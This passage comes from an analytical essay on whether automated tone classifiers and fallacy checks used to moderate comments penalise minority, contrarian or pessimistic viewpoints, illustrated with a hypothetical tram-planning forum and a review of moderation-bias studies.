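Sanders and Young wrote about social groups rather than viewpoints, but the two can coincide when the people a plan harms both oppose it and are upset about it. Suppose the tram's route runs through one neighbourhood, whose residents face three years of roadworks. They might write most of the sceptical comments and most of the angry ones. A tone rule that applied equally to every viewpoint would then remove more comments from these residents, who have the most to lose, than from other people.

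Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, apply this criticism to software. They argue that cleaning up biased training data isn't enough, because the standard itself favours people with more education and more practice in formal argument. They also say that developers reduce scholars' complicated ideas of civility to things a program can detect, such as vulgarity and name-calling. One model they describe also looks for disparaging remarks about an idea. That goes beyond tone, since a member can call the passenger forecasts rubbish without insulting anyone.

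Hickerson and Gastil (2008), in *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*, used American juries to test the claim about groups. If Sanders and Young were right, women, especially those of lower social status, should have come away less satisfied. Hickerson and Gastil surveyed more than 3,000 jurors and found that gender and other demographic differences were poor predictors of satisfaction, including satisfaction with the deliberation itself. Emotion mattered to both men and women. This is decent evidence against a sweeping version of the critique. But a juror can be satisfied without having influenced anyone, and a jury is a very sheltered setting, where twelve or fewer people have to hear each other out with no filter between them. Hickerson and Gastil also didn't compare jurors who held minority opinions about the verdict with the rest.

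### The case for civility rules

An unmoderated forum isn't neutral either. In a town where nine people in ten want the tram, a sceptic who posts faces nine potential hecklers for every ally, and a supporter faces the reverse. If everyone is free to jeer, the majority will jeer more because there are more of them. A rule against insults limits the majority's advantage, which is why Mill thought it more important to restrain abuse of unpopular opinions than abuse of popular ones. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes a study based on similar reasoning. Six communities were created on Reddit, a large discussion site, and two of them stressed civility norms, in the hope that less toxic discussion would make it easier for people worried about harassment to take part.

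Most opinions can also be reworded politely without losing their meaning, as Viafoura's figure for personal attacks suggests. Rewording takes a writer about a minute and makes the comment a little less satisfying to write. Harlan would say it also removes some emotional force, and he'd be right, but the interests of the members targeted by that force matter too.

It is also not obvious that the weak gain when a forum relaxes its standards. Levine grants that reason-giving can favour the privileged, who are good at it and can hire lawyers to do it for them. But he replies that privileged people may also feel no obligation to give reasons at all. The autocrat says "because I said so", and people without power have long demanded something better. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, likewise defends deliberation against the objections that Young raised on behalf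 of political activists. In the tram forum, the sceptics benefit most from a rule that makes supporters answer the point about forecasts instead of mocking whoever raised it.

Young's proposals are more compatible with a rule against insults than her criticisms might suggest. She wanted political discussion to include storytelling, rhetoric and "greeting", by which she meant openly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade, and insulting them is a poor way to do that.

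Finally, the owner of a private site is entitled to set rules about tone, as a club is, but may not know whom those rules will affect. An owner who wants both courtesy and the views of sceptics has a reason to find out.

The defence is strong for rules against insults, slurs and threats, but weaker for vague ones such as "keep the discussion constructive". Carstens and Friess cite the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi, who warned in 2004 that treating mere rudeness as incivility could stifle heated debate. She wanted to reserve the word "incivility" for behaviour that damages a democratic society, especially attacks on social groups.

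### Do dissenters write more heatedly?

Dissenters may break the tone rule more often, because people get frustrated when they keep losing an argument and express themselves more forcefully when they feel ignored. If so, even a perfect classifier would flag dissenters more often, and the extra flags wouldn't be errors.

A rule about tone could fall harder on unpopular views if people are ruder when they are in the minority. Some evidence for this comes from a newspaper's discussion forum, where Rains et al. (2017) found that conservatives were more likely to be uncivil when other conservatives made up a smaller share of the discussion. Rains et al. had expected the opposite, on the theory that anonymous people act out their group identity. But the result concerns one political camp, and a conservative can easily be in the majority on a particular question, so it doesn't show that dissenters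 in general are ruder than the people they disagree with. A real difference could also go unseen if the angriest dissenters have stopped posting.

### Do raters mistake disagreement for rudeness?

A classifier can learn its raters' dislike of an opinion. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) suggests that raters may be less likely to call a comment toxic when they share its ideas. For example, a fan may find it toxic to say that the home team sucks, but not that the other team is stupid. The paper describes this as an undesirable kind of subjectivity, but the example only illustrates the effect and does not measure it.

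Experiments suggest that the effect is real. *Partisan Bias of Perceived Incivility and its Political Consequences* (Liang and Zhang, 2021) reports two survey experiments in Hong Kong, with 1,207 and 611 people, which found a partisan bias in how uncivil people thought disagreeing comments were. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (Vargiu, Nai and Garzia) describes an experiment with 1,884 Americans that varied who made a political attack, how and when. People found an attack more uncivil when it came from a candidate described as more aggressive. They might also find a sceptic's comments more uncivil if the sceptic has a reputation for being difficult.

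In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters labelled comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, looking for hope speech, a supportive category that is nearly the reverse of toxicity. Their political leanings affected their disagreements more than their sexual orientation did. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and ran them on 50,000 new comments from each news channel. The Democratic and independent models agreed with each other more than either did with the Republican one. So the choice of raters can affect how a model labels comments they never saw.

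Studies that compare social groups also find differences, but not in a consistent direction. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a control pool of raters called 7.2% of comments toxic and an African American pool called 4.5% toxic, but the control pool was less likely than the African American and LGBTQ raters to see threats. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asians. These results show that toxicity ratings depend on who the raters are, but not whether raters punish minority opinions.

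A rater who marks a civil objection as rude makes an error that a perfect classifier wouldn't repeat. But the error works against views that are unpopular with the raters, who may live far from the forum's users. If most raters dislike expensive tram lines, the software could favour the sceptics. None of these studies tested whether people hear a pessimistic forecast as rude, though it seems likely enough under a definition that includes "unreasonable". If a site's own rule forbids negativity, flagging a gloomy forecast is correct under that rule, and a more accurate classifier would flag more of them.

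### Do training data link some topics with abuse?

A classifier can also misjudge comments when every rater has been fair. If people often insult each other while discussing a topic, the topic's vocabulary will appear often in comments labelled toxic, and the model may give higher toxicity scores to any comment that uses those words. This may be why "Liberals are not stupid" scored as so toxic. Researchers have measured such errors, mostly for mentions of social groups and for dialects.

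A penalty on a topic isn't automatically a penalty on a viewpoint. If the word "tram" adds 0.1 to every score, it penalises supporters and sceptics equally. The penalties become unequal when the two sides use different words. Sceptics will write "shortfall", "bailout" and "white elephant" more often than supporters do, and if angry sceptics used those words in the training data, the moderator will penalise calm sceptics for using them too.

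This sort of error is hard to train away because it can make a model more accurate overall. Suppose 25% of sceptical comments are heated and only 10% of supportive ones. A model that detects heat imperfectly will be more accurate, on average, if it scores comments with sceptical vocabulary as slightly more heated. But it will also mislabel more calm sceptical comments as heated. A perfect classifier wouldn't need this shortcut, because it could identify calm comments without it.

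### Do dissenters attract more hostile replies and reports?

Many sites let readers report comments, and people with a minority view have more opponents who might report them. Suppose the tram forum has 900 supporters and 100 sceptics, and everyone reports 1% of the comments they disagree with. The average sceptical comment gets nine reports and the average supportive comment gets one, even though both sides report at the same rate. If the site holds any comment that gets at least five reports, and readers decide independently, it will hold nearly all the sceptical comments and almost none of the supportive ones.

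Real camps may not be equally willing to report posts. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* asked Americans about false headlines. The probability that a Democrat would report one as harmful was 0.49, compared with 0.27 for a Republican, and Democrats were about twice as likely to want it removed. These results concern misinformation rather than tone, but they suggest that the number of reports depends on who is in the majority as well as on its size.

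If a reader wrongly reports a calm comment, a perfect classifier could overrule the report, provided the site let the classifier make the final decision. Hostile replies are a harder problem. A sceptic who receives many sneering replies may eventually sneer back, and that does break the rule. Other sceptics may stop commenting. In *Hostile comments and withdrawal from public discourse*, Hu (2026) surveyed 512 Chinese news readers to test whether feelings of exclusion and fear of isolation link hostile comments to withdrawal. A perfect classifier would flag the provoked sceptic, but it would also flag the sneers, and if it did so quickly enough, the sceptic might never see them.

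### What happens to a thousand comments

An invented example shows how much of the difference better accuracy could remove. A forum receives 900 comments that express the majority view and 100 that express the minority view. Among the majority's comments, 10% are heated, meaning that they break the rule against insults. Among the minority's, 25% are. The software flags 80% of the heated comments from each side, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the majority's calm comments and 6% of the minority's. The site publishes every comment that the software doesn't flag.

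| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Comments submitted | 900 | 100 |
| Heated comments | 90 | 25 |
| Heated comments flagged | 72 | 20 |
| Calm comments | 810 | 75 |
| Calm comments flagged | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| All comments flagged | 88.2 | 24.5 |
| Flag rate | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Comments published | 811.8 | 75.5 |

The minority's flag rate is two and a half times the majority's. The minority's share falls from 10% of submitted comments to 8.5% of published ones (75.5 of 887.3, averaged over many such batches).

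The same sum works for any forum. If h is the share of a side's comments that are heated, d the share of heated comments that the software flags, and e the share of calm comments that it wrongly flags, then

flag rate = h × d + (1 − h) × e

Suppose the developers fix the unequal errors, so that the software wrongly flags 2% of calm comments from each side. The minority's flag rate becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 21.5%. The gap between the two sides shrinks by only about a fifth, from 14.7 percentage points to 11.7, and the rest remains because the minority's comments are more often heated.

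A perfect classifier would make the gap in flag rates slightly wider. It would flag every heated comment and no calm ones, so it would flag 10% of the majority's comments and 25% of the minority's, a gap of 15 points. The minority's share of published comments would still be about 8.5%. Calm sceptics would no longer lose comments by mistake, but someone counting flags by viewpoint would see no improvement.

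These results depend heavily on the assumed share of heated comments. If only 12% of the minority's comments were heated, equalising the errors would close about 70% of the gap. The results also depend on why the comments are heated. Suppose ten of the 25 heated minority comments replied to insults, and a faster moderator removed those insults before the sceptics read them. If those ten writers then stayed calm, a perfect classifier would flag 15% of minority comments, and the gap would be 5 points instead of 15. In that forum, removing insults faster would help the minority far more than making the classifier more accurate.

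The double standard Mill complained about would appear in the formula as a different d for each group. If raters tended to excuse the majority's insults as honest zeal, the software might learn to flag only 60% of the majority's heated comments while still flagging 80% of the minority's. The majority's flag rate would fall to 7.8%, but no sceptic could complain of being wrongly flagged as a result.

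An auditor who reread only the flagged comments could easily miss the unequal errors in the original example. Of the flagged comments, 16.2 of the majority's 88.2 were calm, as were 4.5 of the minority's 24.5, or 18.4% for each side. The software would look equally reliable for both sides, although a calm minority comment was three times as likely to be flagged as a calm majority one. To find the difference, the auditor would have to take calm comments from each side and check what share the software flags.

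## Do tone classifiers flag some views more than others when tested?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that toxicity classifiers give higher scores to some topics, groups, dialects and political camps than to others. They have rarely tested whether a calm comment on one side of a question scores higher than an equally calm comment on the other. In most published comparisons, the two sides also wrote differently, so a higher score for one side could mean that its members were ruder, that the classifier scored their comments wrongly, or both.

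Researchers ran these tests outside live moderation. They collected or wrote text, sent it to the software and compared the scores. This let them try millions of texts and any threshold, but they couldn't see how commenters would have reacted to moderation.

### Filtering five million political tweets

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2026) provides the most detailed measurement of what a toxicity filter removes from political conversation. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz collected about 400 million tweets posted between 2014 and early 2022 by a random sample of American Twitter accounts. They identified the political tweets with a classifier that matched human labels about 90% of the time, then drew 5 million of those at random and used Perspective to score each one for toxicity.

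Next, they deleted every tweet that scored above a threshold and compared the remainder with the original set. A threshold of 0.8 deletes about 3% of the tweets, and 0.5 deletes about 10%.

Habibi and colleagues compared the content of the two sets using embeddings, because counting topics wouldn't have been enough. If one party's supporters wrote half the tweets on every topic, a filter could delete all of them without changing any topic's share of the total. A language model trained on tweets turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as its coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. Tweets with similar meanings lie close together, so the whole set forms a cloud of points, and deleting tweets changes the cloud.

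### How the distortion measure works

The Bhattacharyya distance is a standard measure of how little two probability distributions overlap. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the two clouds at a point x, their overlap is

BC = ∫ √(p(x) × q(x)) dx

The overlap (BC) is 1 for identical clouds and 0 for clouds that have nothing in common. The distance is −ln(BC), so identical clouds have a distance of 0.

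When both clouds have roughly the bell shape of a normal distribution, the distance depends only on their centres and spreads:

D = ⅛ × (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ × ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the clouds before and after filtering. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how far the tweets spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. Σ is the average of the two matrices, and det is the determinant, which gives the overall spread as a single number.

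The first term measures how far the centre moved, and the second measures how much the spread changed. The formula printed in the paper omits the logarithm from the second term. This must be a slip, because it would put two identical clouds ½ apart, and Habibi and colleagues state that identical distributions have a distance of zero.

The two terms are easier to see in one dimension. Suppose the comments in the tram forum lie on a line from fierce opposition to fierce support. A filter that deletes equally from both ends leaves the centre where it was, so the first term is zero. But the remaining comments are closer together, and if their variance drops from 4 to 3, the second term is ½ × ln(3.5 / √12), or about 0.005. Small changes like this can add up over 768 dimensions. A filter that deleted only from the opposition end would also move the centre.

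### A narrower range of content

A separate program had sorted the tweets into 67 topics. Deleting the tweets above 0.8 changed the cloud about as much as deleting four whole topics, averaged over 25 random choices of four. Those four topics contained about 6% of the tweets, twice as many as the filter deleted, so the filter distorted the content more per tweet. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no visible effect.

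The paper's text gives the distance in both cases as about 0.7, but the chart's scale ends at 0.10, so the correct figure is presumably 0.07, which corresponds to an overlap of about 93%. To find out how large the distance could get, Habibi and colleagues also deleted an equal number of the tweets farthest from the centre of the cloud. The toxicity filter caused about 20% as much distortion as this deletion did.

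About 96% of the filter's effect came from the second term. The centre of the cloud hardly moved, but the cloud shrank, so the remaining tweets were less varied. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the filter removes outliers, and suggest that these represent positions people express less often. This finding supports the critics of tone rules more than any other. However, a tweet can lie far from the centre because it expresses a rare opinion, covers a rare subject, or uses strange wording, and its distance doesn't show which.

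A simpler measure, the average similarity between pairs of tweets, barely changed in a subset of 500,000 tweets as the filter became stricter. Habibi and colleagues see this as a weakness of the measure, since the many surviving tweets outweigh the few deleted ones. They are probably right, but the result suggests that the comparison with four lost topics may make the loss sound more noticeable than it would be. With 97% of the tweets still there, a casual reader might notice nothing. The losses are among tweets unlike most of the others, which is also where one would look for unpopular views.

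### Is it only the rude words?

A topic labelled "Insults" lost the largest share of its tweets. Topics about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement also lost large shares. The twenty worst-affected topics include the police, protests, prisons, Joe Biden and Mitt Romney. Leaving out the insults topic barely changed the overall result.

A list of topics can't show whose views disappeared. Tweets about racism come from people who condemn it, people who deny that it exists and people who practise it, and tweets about Trump come from both his supporters and his opponents.

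There is also an obvious objection to the whole exercise. Rude language has its own region in the cloud, so deleting rude tweets is bound to change the cloud's shape, even if every opinion and subject survives elsewhere in polite form. Habibi and colleagues tested this by removing toxicity from the embeddings themselves. They had a language model rewrite toxic tweets politely, and compared the embedding of each toxic tweet with that of its rewrite. The differences point from polite wording towards rude wording. A technique called principal component analysis then found ten directions, v₁ to v₁₀, that summarise those differences. Finally, they removed from every tweet's embedding x whatever lay along those directions:

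x̃ = x − (x · v₁)v₁ − (x · v₂)v₂ − … − (x · v₁₀)v₁₀

In the new embeddings, two tweets that differ only along the ten toxic directions have the same coordinates. Deleting the toxic tweets still distorted the content substantially, though somewhat less than before. If rude wording explained all of the distortion, deleting them should have had about as little effect as deleting tweets at random. Removing toxicity from the embeddings by regression instead gave similar results. Replacing toxic tweets with polite rewrites distorted the content less than deleting them did.

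So the filter removed some content along with the rudeness. The amount is less certain because the test depends on the rewrites. Any rudeness that the ten directions missed still counts as content, and any meaning that the language model changed while making the text polite counts as rudeness.

### What the simulation leaves out

Twitter had moderated these tweets before they were collected, so the study measures the effect of a further filter on what Twitter had let through. To isolate the filter's direct effect, Habibi and colleagues deliberately assumed that users would not react to it. On a real site, some rude users would tone down their language, and some polite ones might post more once the abuse had gone.

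In other checks, the main result held with three different embedding models, with toxicity scores from OpenAI and from an open-source classifier called Detoxify, and with tweets in German and Italian. It also held when the researchers gave more weight to tweets that users had shared more often.

Nobody measured whether the lost opinions were unpopular, which is the most important gap for a tram sceptic. The distance shows that the content changed, but not which views were removed. A filter could also shrink the cloud by deleting comments from the rudest members of a large majority. The study is therefore good evidence that a toxicity filter narrows political discussion, but only weak evidence that it does so at the expense of minority views. Habibi and colleagues also point out that perfect accuracy wouldn't remove the distortion, as in the invented forum with a thousand comments.

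### Posts that recount racism

The finding about racism as a topic fits with more specific research. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) studied posts on a social media platform for American neighbourhoods, comparing those that described users' experiences of racial discrimination with those about bad experiences unrelated to race. Lee found that both algorithms and humans censored the posts about discrimination more.

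Both sets of posts described something unpleasant, so negativity alone can't easily explain the difference. The journal article that followed in 2024 reported the same pattern for five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest language models at the time. In a further experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed thought less of the community and of their place in it. The experiment didn't measure whether they would post less, but it suggests one way suppression could have a chilling effect.

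A likely reason for the flags is that people who describe racism often have to repeat what somebody said to them. Rho (2024) studied how the language of racial microaggressions, which are everyday, often indirect slights, differs from the language in which Black users recount them. Software that can't tell the two apart will flag the person who complains about a slight along with the person who made it.

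Strictly speaking, none of this tests how classifiers treat viewpoints. A post about a suspicious neighbour reports an experience rather than a viewpoint, although other residents may dispute what happened. But the person who posted it would find little comfort in learning that the software had flagged it for its topic.

### Audits of commercial services

Most audits of moderation software compare social groups. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services: Perspective and its counterparts from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people and missed hatred expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than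 the rest.

The services also wrongly flagged counter-speech, or replies that challenge a hateful remark. These replies often quote the remark or borrow its vocabulary, so a classifier that relies on individual words can mistake them for the view they oppose. Counter-speech is closer to a viewpoint than most of what the audit covered, because the writer is taking a side. But opposition to hatred is usually the popular side, so these errors don't show that the services penalize dissent.

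An earlier set of tests, called HateCheck, found similar problems in Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective did better than the research models in the same tests but still struggled with counter-speech, slurs reclaimed by the targeted group, and negation. "Liberals are not stupid" is an example of negation. HateCheck found no systematic bias in Perspective against particular groups, though the tests didn't cover dialect.

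Training data can cause such errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe a hate-speech dataset in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could easily learn to treat one person's favourite subjects as signs of racism.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five services, including Perspective and systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. They looked only at text that the services should have passed, and divided the false positive rate for each group by the false positive rate for the whole dataset:

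speech suppression = group's false positive rate / overall false positive rate

A value above 1 means that the software wrongly flags text about a group more often than average. Seven of the nine groups in the audit had values above 1, with slight variation between services. The other two were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and white people as well as women and minorities, so mentioning an identity seems to carry some risk of being wrongly flagged. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

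The same ratio would work for viewpoints. In the invented forum of a thousand comments, the software wrongly flagged 6% of the minority's calm comments and 2.3% of all calm comments, so the ratio is about 2.6 for the minority and about 0.9 for the majority. To calculate it for a real forum, someone would have to label a few thousand calm comments by the side they take.

### Dialect

The best-known example of unfair scoring concerns dialect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of what they called White-aligned English. A friendly message written in African American English could therefore be flagged.

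*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by Sap's group, looked at the people who rate the training data. It reported that more conservative raters scored posts in African American English as more offensive, but Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in their scores for these posts. Many researchers have since tried to make classifiers fairer to dialects.

A classifier that penalises dialect could also let through fewer sceptical comments if most of the tram's opponents live in the neighbourhood on its route and write in the local dialect.

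### Comparisons of political camps

Several studies have compared how classifiers score posts from opposite political sides. In *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, Oh and Downey (2024) ran Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion from Ireland in 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. They automatically inferred each user's gender and position on abortion. In both countries, Perspective gave higher scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights.

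Oh and Downey argue that Perspective equates incivility with toxicity, and that incivility is a tool for people who are fighting injustice. On their account, the software may have judged the tone correctly, and the main mistake was to penalise it. They would rather have moderators look for intolerance, which Perspective often missed when writers expressed it politely. Their argument is close to Young's criticism of calm deliberation, but adds data. However, their conference paper gives only the direction of the differences, not their size, and it doesn't compare supporters and opponents who wrote equally calmly.

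The higher-scoring view was also probably not the unpopular one. Irish voters backed abortion rights by about two to one in the May 2018 referendum. Opinion among Irish Twitter users may have differed, but if it matched the national result, Perspective gave higher scores to the majority view.

In American party politics, the conservative side has sometimes scored as more toxic. *F*** You Biden* (2026) reports that Republican posts on X were more toxic than Democratic ones, though with samples so large, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Democratic posts, however, attracted more toxic replies. Users from both parties wrote more toxic replies to the other party than to their own. About 270,000 Republican accounts engaged with Democratic posts, compared with about 74,000 Democratic accounts that engaged with Republican ones.

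*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) compares left-leaning and right-leaning posts about the same election issue, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for differences in view. Right-leaning posts were more often toxic on most issues, and neutral posts were consistently the least toxic. A filter that used these scores would favour people who take no side. That could matter more for a forum than a modest gap between left and right, because anyone with an unpopular view has taken a side.

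*Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) is more informative about being in the minority. The researchers sampled 100,000 top-level comments for each combination of camp and video, and calculated the percentage that Perspective rated as toxic.

| Who commented | On left-leaning videos | On right-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 15.73% | 16.31% |
| Conservatives | 15.77% | 14.44% |

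Liberals and conservatives were both slightly more toxic on the other side's videos, by 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. They also received more hostile replies there. This fits the idea that people write more heatedly among opponents, but the differences are small and don't suggest that a site's dissenters will be two or three times as rude as everyone else.

None of these comparisons shows how much of a camp's score comes from rudeness and how much comes from calm comments misjudged by the classifier. To isolate the misjudgements, researchers would have to compare comments from different camps that have the same tone.

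### The same praise for different groups

A test can hold tone fixed and change only the view, for example by comparing the software's scores for "I expect the tram to lose money" and "I expect the tram to make money." Few published tests do this for political opinions. In the closest study, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested hate-speech detection in seven systems: Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general language models.

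Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by the name of one of 125 groups (17 of them ideological) and a hateful, neutral or positive statement about that group. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same when the group changed, any difference between groups had to come from the group's name.

The positive sentences are the most useful for testing viewpoint bias because they contain no hostility to detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, most systems gave ordinary praise an average score below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1 and scored praise of some groups much higher. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and of Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and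 OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.000. Praise of "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across all the systems.

With tone held fixed, at least one commercial service reacted to the politics of a sentence. Whether that was a mistake depends on the site. Many forums would treat praise of the Klan as a breach of their rules, however polite it was, and under such rules the view isn't legitimate. It is harder to justify a system that flags all praise of a political movement, whatever the site's owner thinks of the movement. Both cases are also very different from a gloomy forecast about passenger numbers. The test covered hate speech, and Fasching and Lelkes concede that template sentences may not capture the nuances of real ones.

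Perspective also gave praise of "stupid people" an average score of 0.596. As with the sentence about liberals, the word "stupid" seems to have affected the score more than the sentence's meaning did.

When tested on hateful sentences, the systems protected political groups unevenly. Averaged over all systems, hostile sentences about ideological groups scored 0.557, compared with 0.786 for the same sentences about racial groups. The systems also disagreed widely about individual targets. Identical attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. A site that replaces Perspective this month could therefore change which political insults its members see, even if its rules stay the same.

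Fasching and Lelkes found a further inconsistency when they asked four general language models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict. The score at which a model switched to "yes" varied by group. The models were all from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

More recent work suggests that better models alone haven't solved the problem. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, gave language models political personas and had them judge hate speech. Models with the usual safety training were right 69.0% of the time. Models with very little of it were right 64.1% of the time and were influenced more by the persona. Performance also varied by targeted group, and all the models had trouble with irony.

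Site owners who write their own prompts might shift the moderator's judgements unintentionally, for example by describing it as a loyal member of a progressive or conservative community just to set a friendly mood. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found the models overconfident, so a site can't safely limit human review to the cases a model marks as uncertain.

### Calm but gloomy

Critics of tone rules worry about the rules' effect on pessimists as well as contrarians, but there is even less evidence about pessimists. None of these researchers compared calm, gloomy comments with calm, cheerful ones. Lee's study comes closest, but both of its sets of posts were negative, so it can't show how negative posts fare compared with positive ones.

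Such a test takes some care to design. "The tram will lose money" differs from "the tram will make money" in viewpoint, but it is also the gloomier sentence, so a higher score for the first could be a penalty on either. Supporters can be gloomy too, however, and sceptics can be cheerful:

| | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | "The tram will bring the high street back to life." | "Without the tram, the high street will die." |
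| Sceptic | "Better buses would get us there sooner, and for less." | "The tram will lose money for thirty years." |

If the software penalises gloom, both gloomy comments will score higher than the cheerful ones. If it penalises scepticism, both sceptical comments will score higher than the supportive ones. A researcher would need many versions of each comment so that a single word, such as "die", couldn't determine the result.

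A penalty on gloom alone would still affect sceptics more if they wrote most of the gloomy comments. But sceptics with an alternative to recommend, such as better buses, could avoid the penalty.

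## Do fallacy checks misjudge contrarian and pessimistic arguments?

Fallacy checks often flag sound arguments that have the same form as a well-known mistake. Researchers have measured this error several times, most recently in August 2026. They haven't measured whether it affects contrarians and pessimists more than other people, although those writers rely on some of the patterns the software looks for.

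A fallacy check is an automated test for recognised patterns of bad reasoning, such as the personal attack or the slippery slope (an argument that one step will lead by stages to disaster). The LessWrong proposal would use one to send back illogical drafts. A mistaken flag is harder to deal with when it is for bad reasoning than when it is for rudeness. If software that returns drafts with advice, such as Respectify, flags the word "idiot", the tram sceptic can delete it, but if the software flags the argument, the sceptic has to give it up or disguise it as a different one.

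### How software looks for fallacies

Developers train many fallacy detectors the way they train toxicity classifiers, on examples that people have labelled. Each argument is labelled with the name of a fallacy or with "none". For the CoCoLoFa dataset, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) recruited 143 crowdworkers, who used a language model to help produce 7,706 labelled comments on 648 news articles. Developers can instead give a language model a list of fallacies and ask which, if any, a comment contains.

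Rudeness is easier to score than soundness because it depends on readers' reactions. In the sense that Perspective measures, a comment is rude if most readers find it rude. Whether an argument is sound usually depends on facts that the comment doesn't contain, and an argument can be sound even if most readers dislike it.

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty "argumentation schemes", or patterns of everyday reasoning, and gave each a set of critical questions. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) explain in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild* that an argument that follows a scheme is fallacious only if it fails one of the questions. In the scheme for personal attacks, the attacker claims that we shouldn't accept someone's argument because that person has a bad character. The critical questions are whether evidence supports the allegation, whether character is relevant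 to the discussion, and whether the attacker wants us to reject the person's argument outright or only give it less weight.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reached a similar view using probability theory. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), they examined three classic fallacies, including the slippery slope, and showed that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. They concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content, not their form. They treat an argument as evidence that should change a reader's degree of belief by an amount that depends on its content. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they tested whether the factors that matter in the theory also affect how strong people find such arguments, and took the results as support for extending the theory to everyday argument.

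### A slippery slope at 73% and at 6%

The tram sceptic might write: "If we build this line, it will lose money. Then the council will cut the buses to cover the loss, and people on the estates won't be able to get to work." This is a slippery slope with three steps. The chance that the whole chain happens is

P(bad outcome) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance of a step, given that the steps before it have happened. If each step is 90% likely, the chance of the bad outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If each is 40% likely, it is about 6%.

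The comment is worded identically in both cases. A figure of 90% may be about right in a town where the last two forecasts were far too high and the council has cut buses before, while even 40% could be generous in a town with a good record and money in reserve. A checker that only matches form has to give the comment the same verdict in both towns, so it will either flag a good forecast or pass a bad one.

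Textbooks rightly warn against slippery slopes, because long chains are weaker than they sound. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the last, the final outcome has only a 35% chance. But a small chance can justify a warning if the outcome is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. Even a checker that knew every probability would have to work out whether the sceptic was predicting the bus cuts or saying that the risk wasn't worth taking. Stancu (2026), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, finds little agreement among philosophers on what to evaluate in such an argument.

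### Warnings, paid experts and popular opinions

Pessimists give warnings, and a warning looks much like an appeal to fear. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for testing fallacy detection, gives the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One annotator may read this as a plausible warning. Another, who knows that Covid-19 doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces, may call it an appeal to fear. They disagree about how the virus spreads, not about logic, so the label depends on the annotator's factual beliefs.

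Contrarians often question the other side's experts, which can look like a personal attack. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks a proposed tram has a 50% chance of making a profit. An independent forecaster would predict a profit for 90% of profitable trams and 20% of unprofitable ones. By Bayes' rule, a favourable forecast should raise the reader's confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A forecaster paid by the tram's builder might predict a profit for 95% of profitable trams and 80% of unprofitable ones. The same forecast should then raise the reader's confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%. A sceptic who points out who paid for the forecast has therefore told the reader something useful, though it would be a fallacy to conclude from the payment alone that the tram will lose money.

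Supporters of the tram use patterns from the same textbooks:

| Comment | Side | Fallacy it resembles | It is sound if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First a loss, then bus cuts, then people can't get to work." | Sceptic | Slippery slope | Each step is likely |
| "You'll be paying for this for thirty years." | Sceptic | Appeal to fear | The cost is real and large |
| "The builder paid for that forecast." | Sceptic | Personal attack | It is true, and only lowers the forecast's weight |
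| "Every transport economist who has studied the route backs it." | Supporter | Appeal to authority | They are experts on this question |
| "Nine people in ten here want it." | Supporter | Appeal to popularity | The question is what people want |

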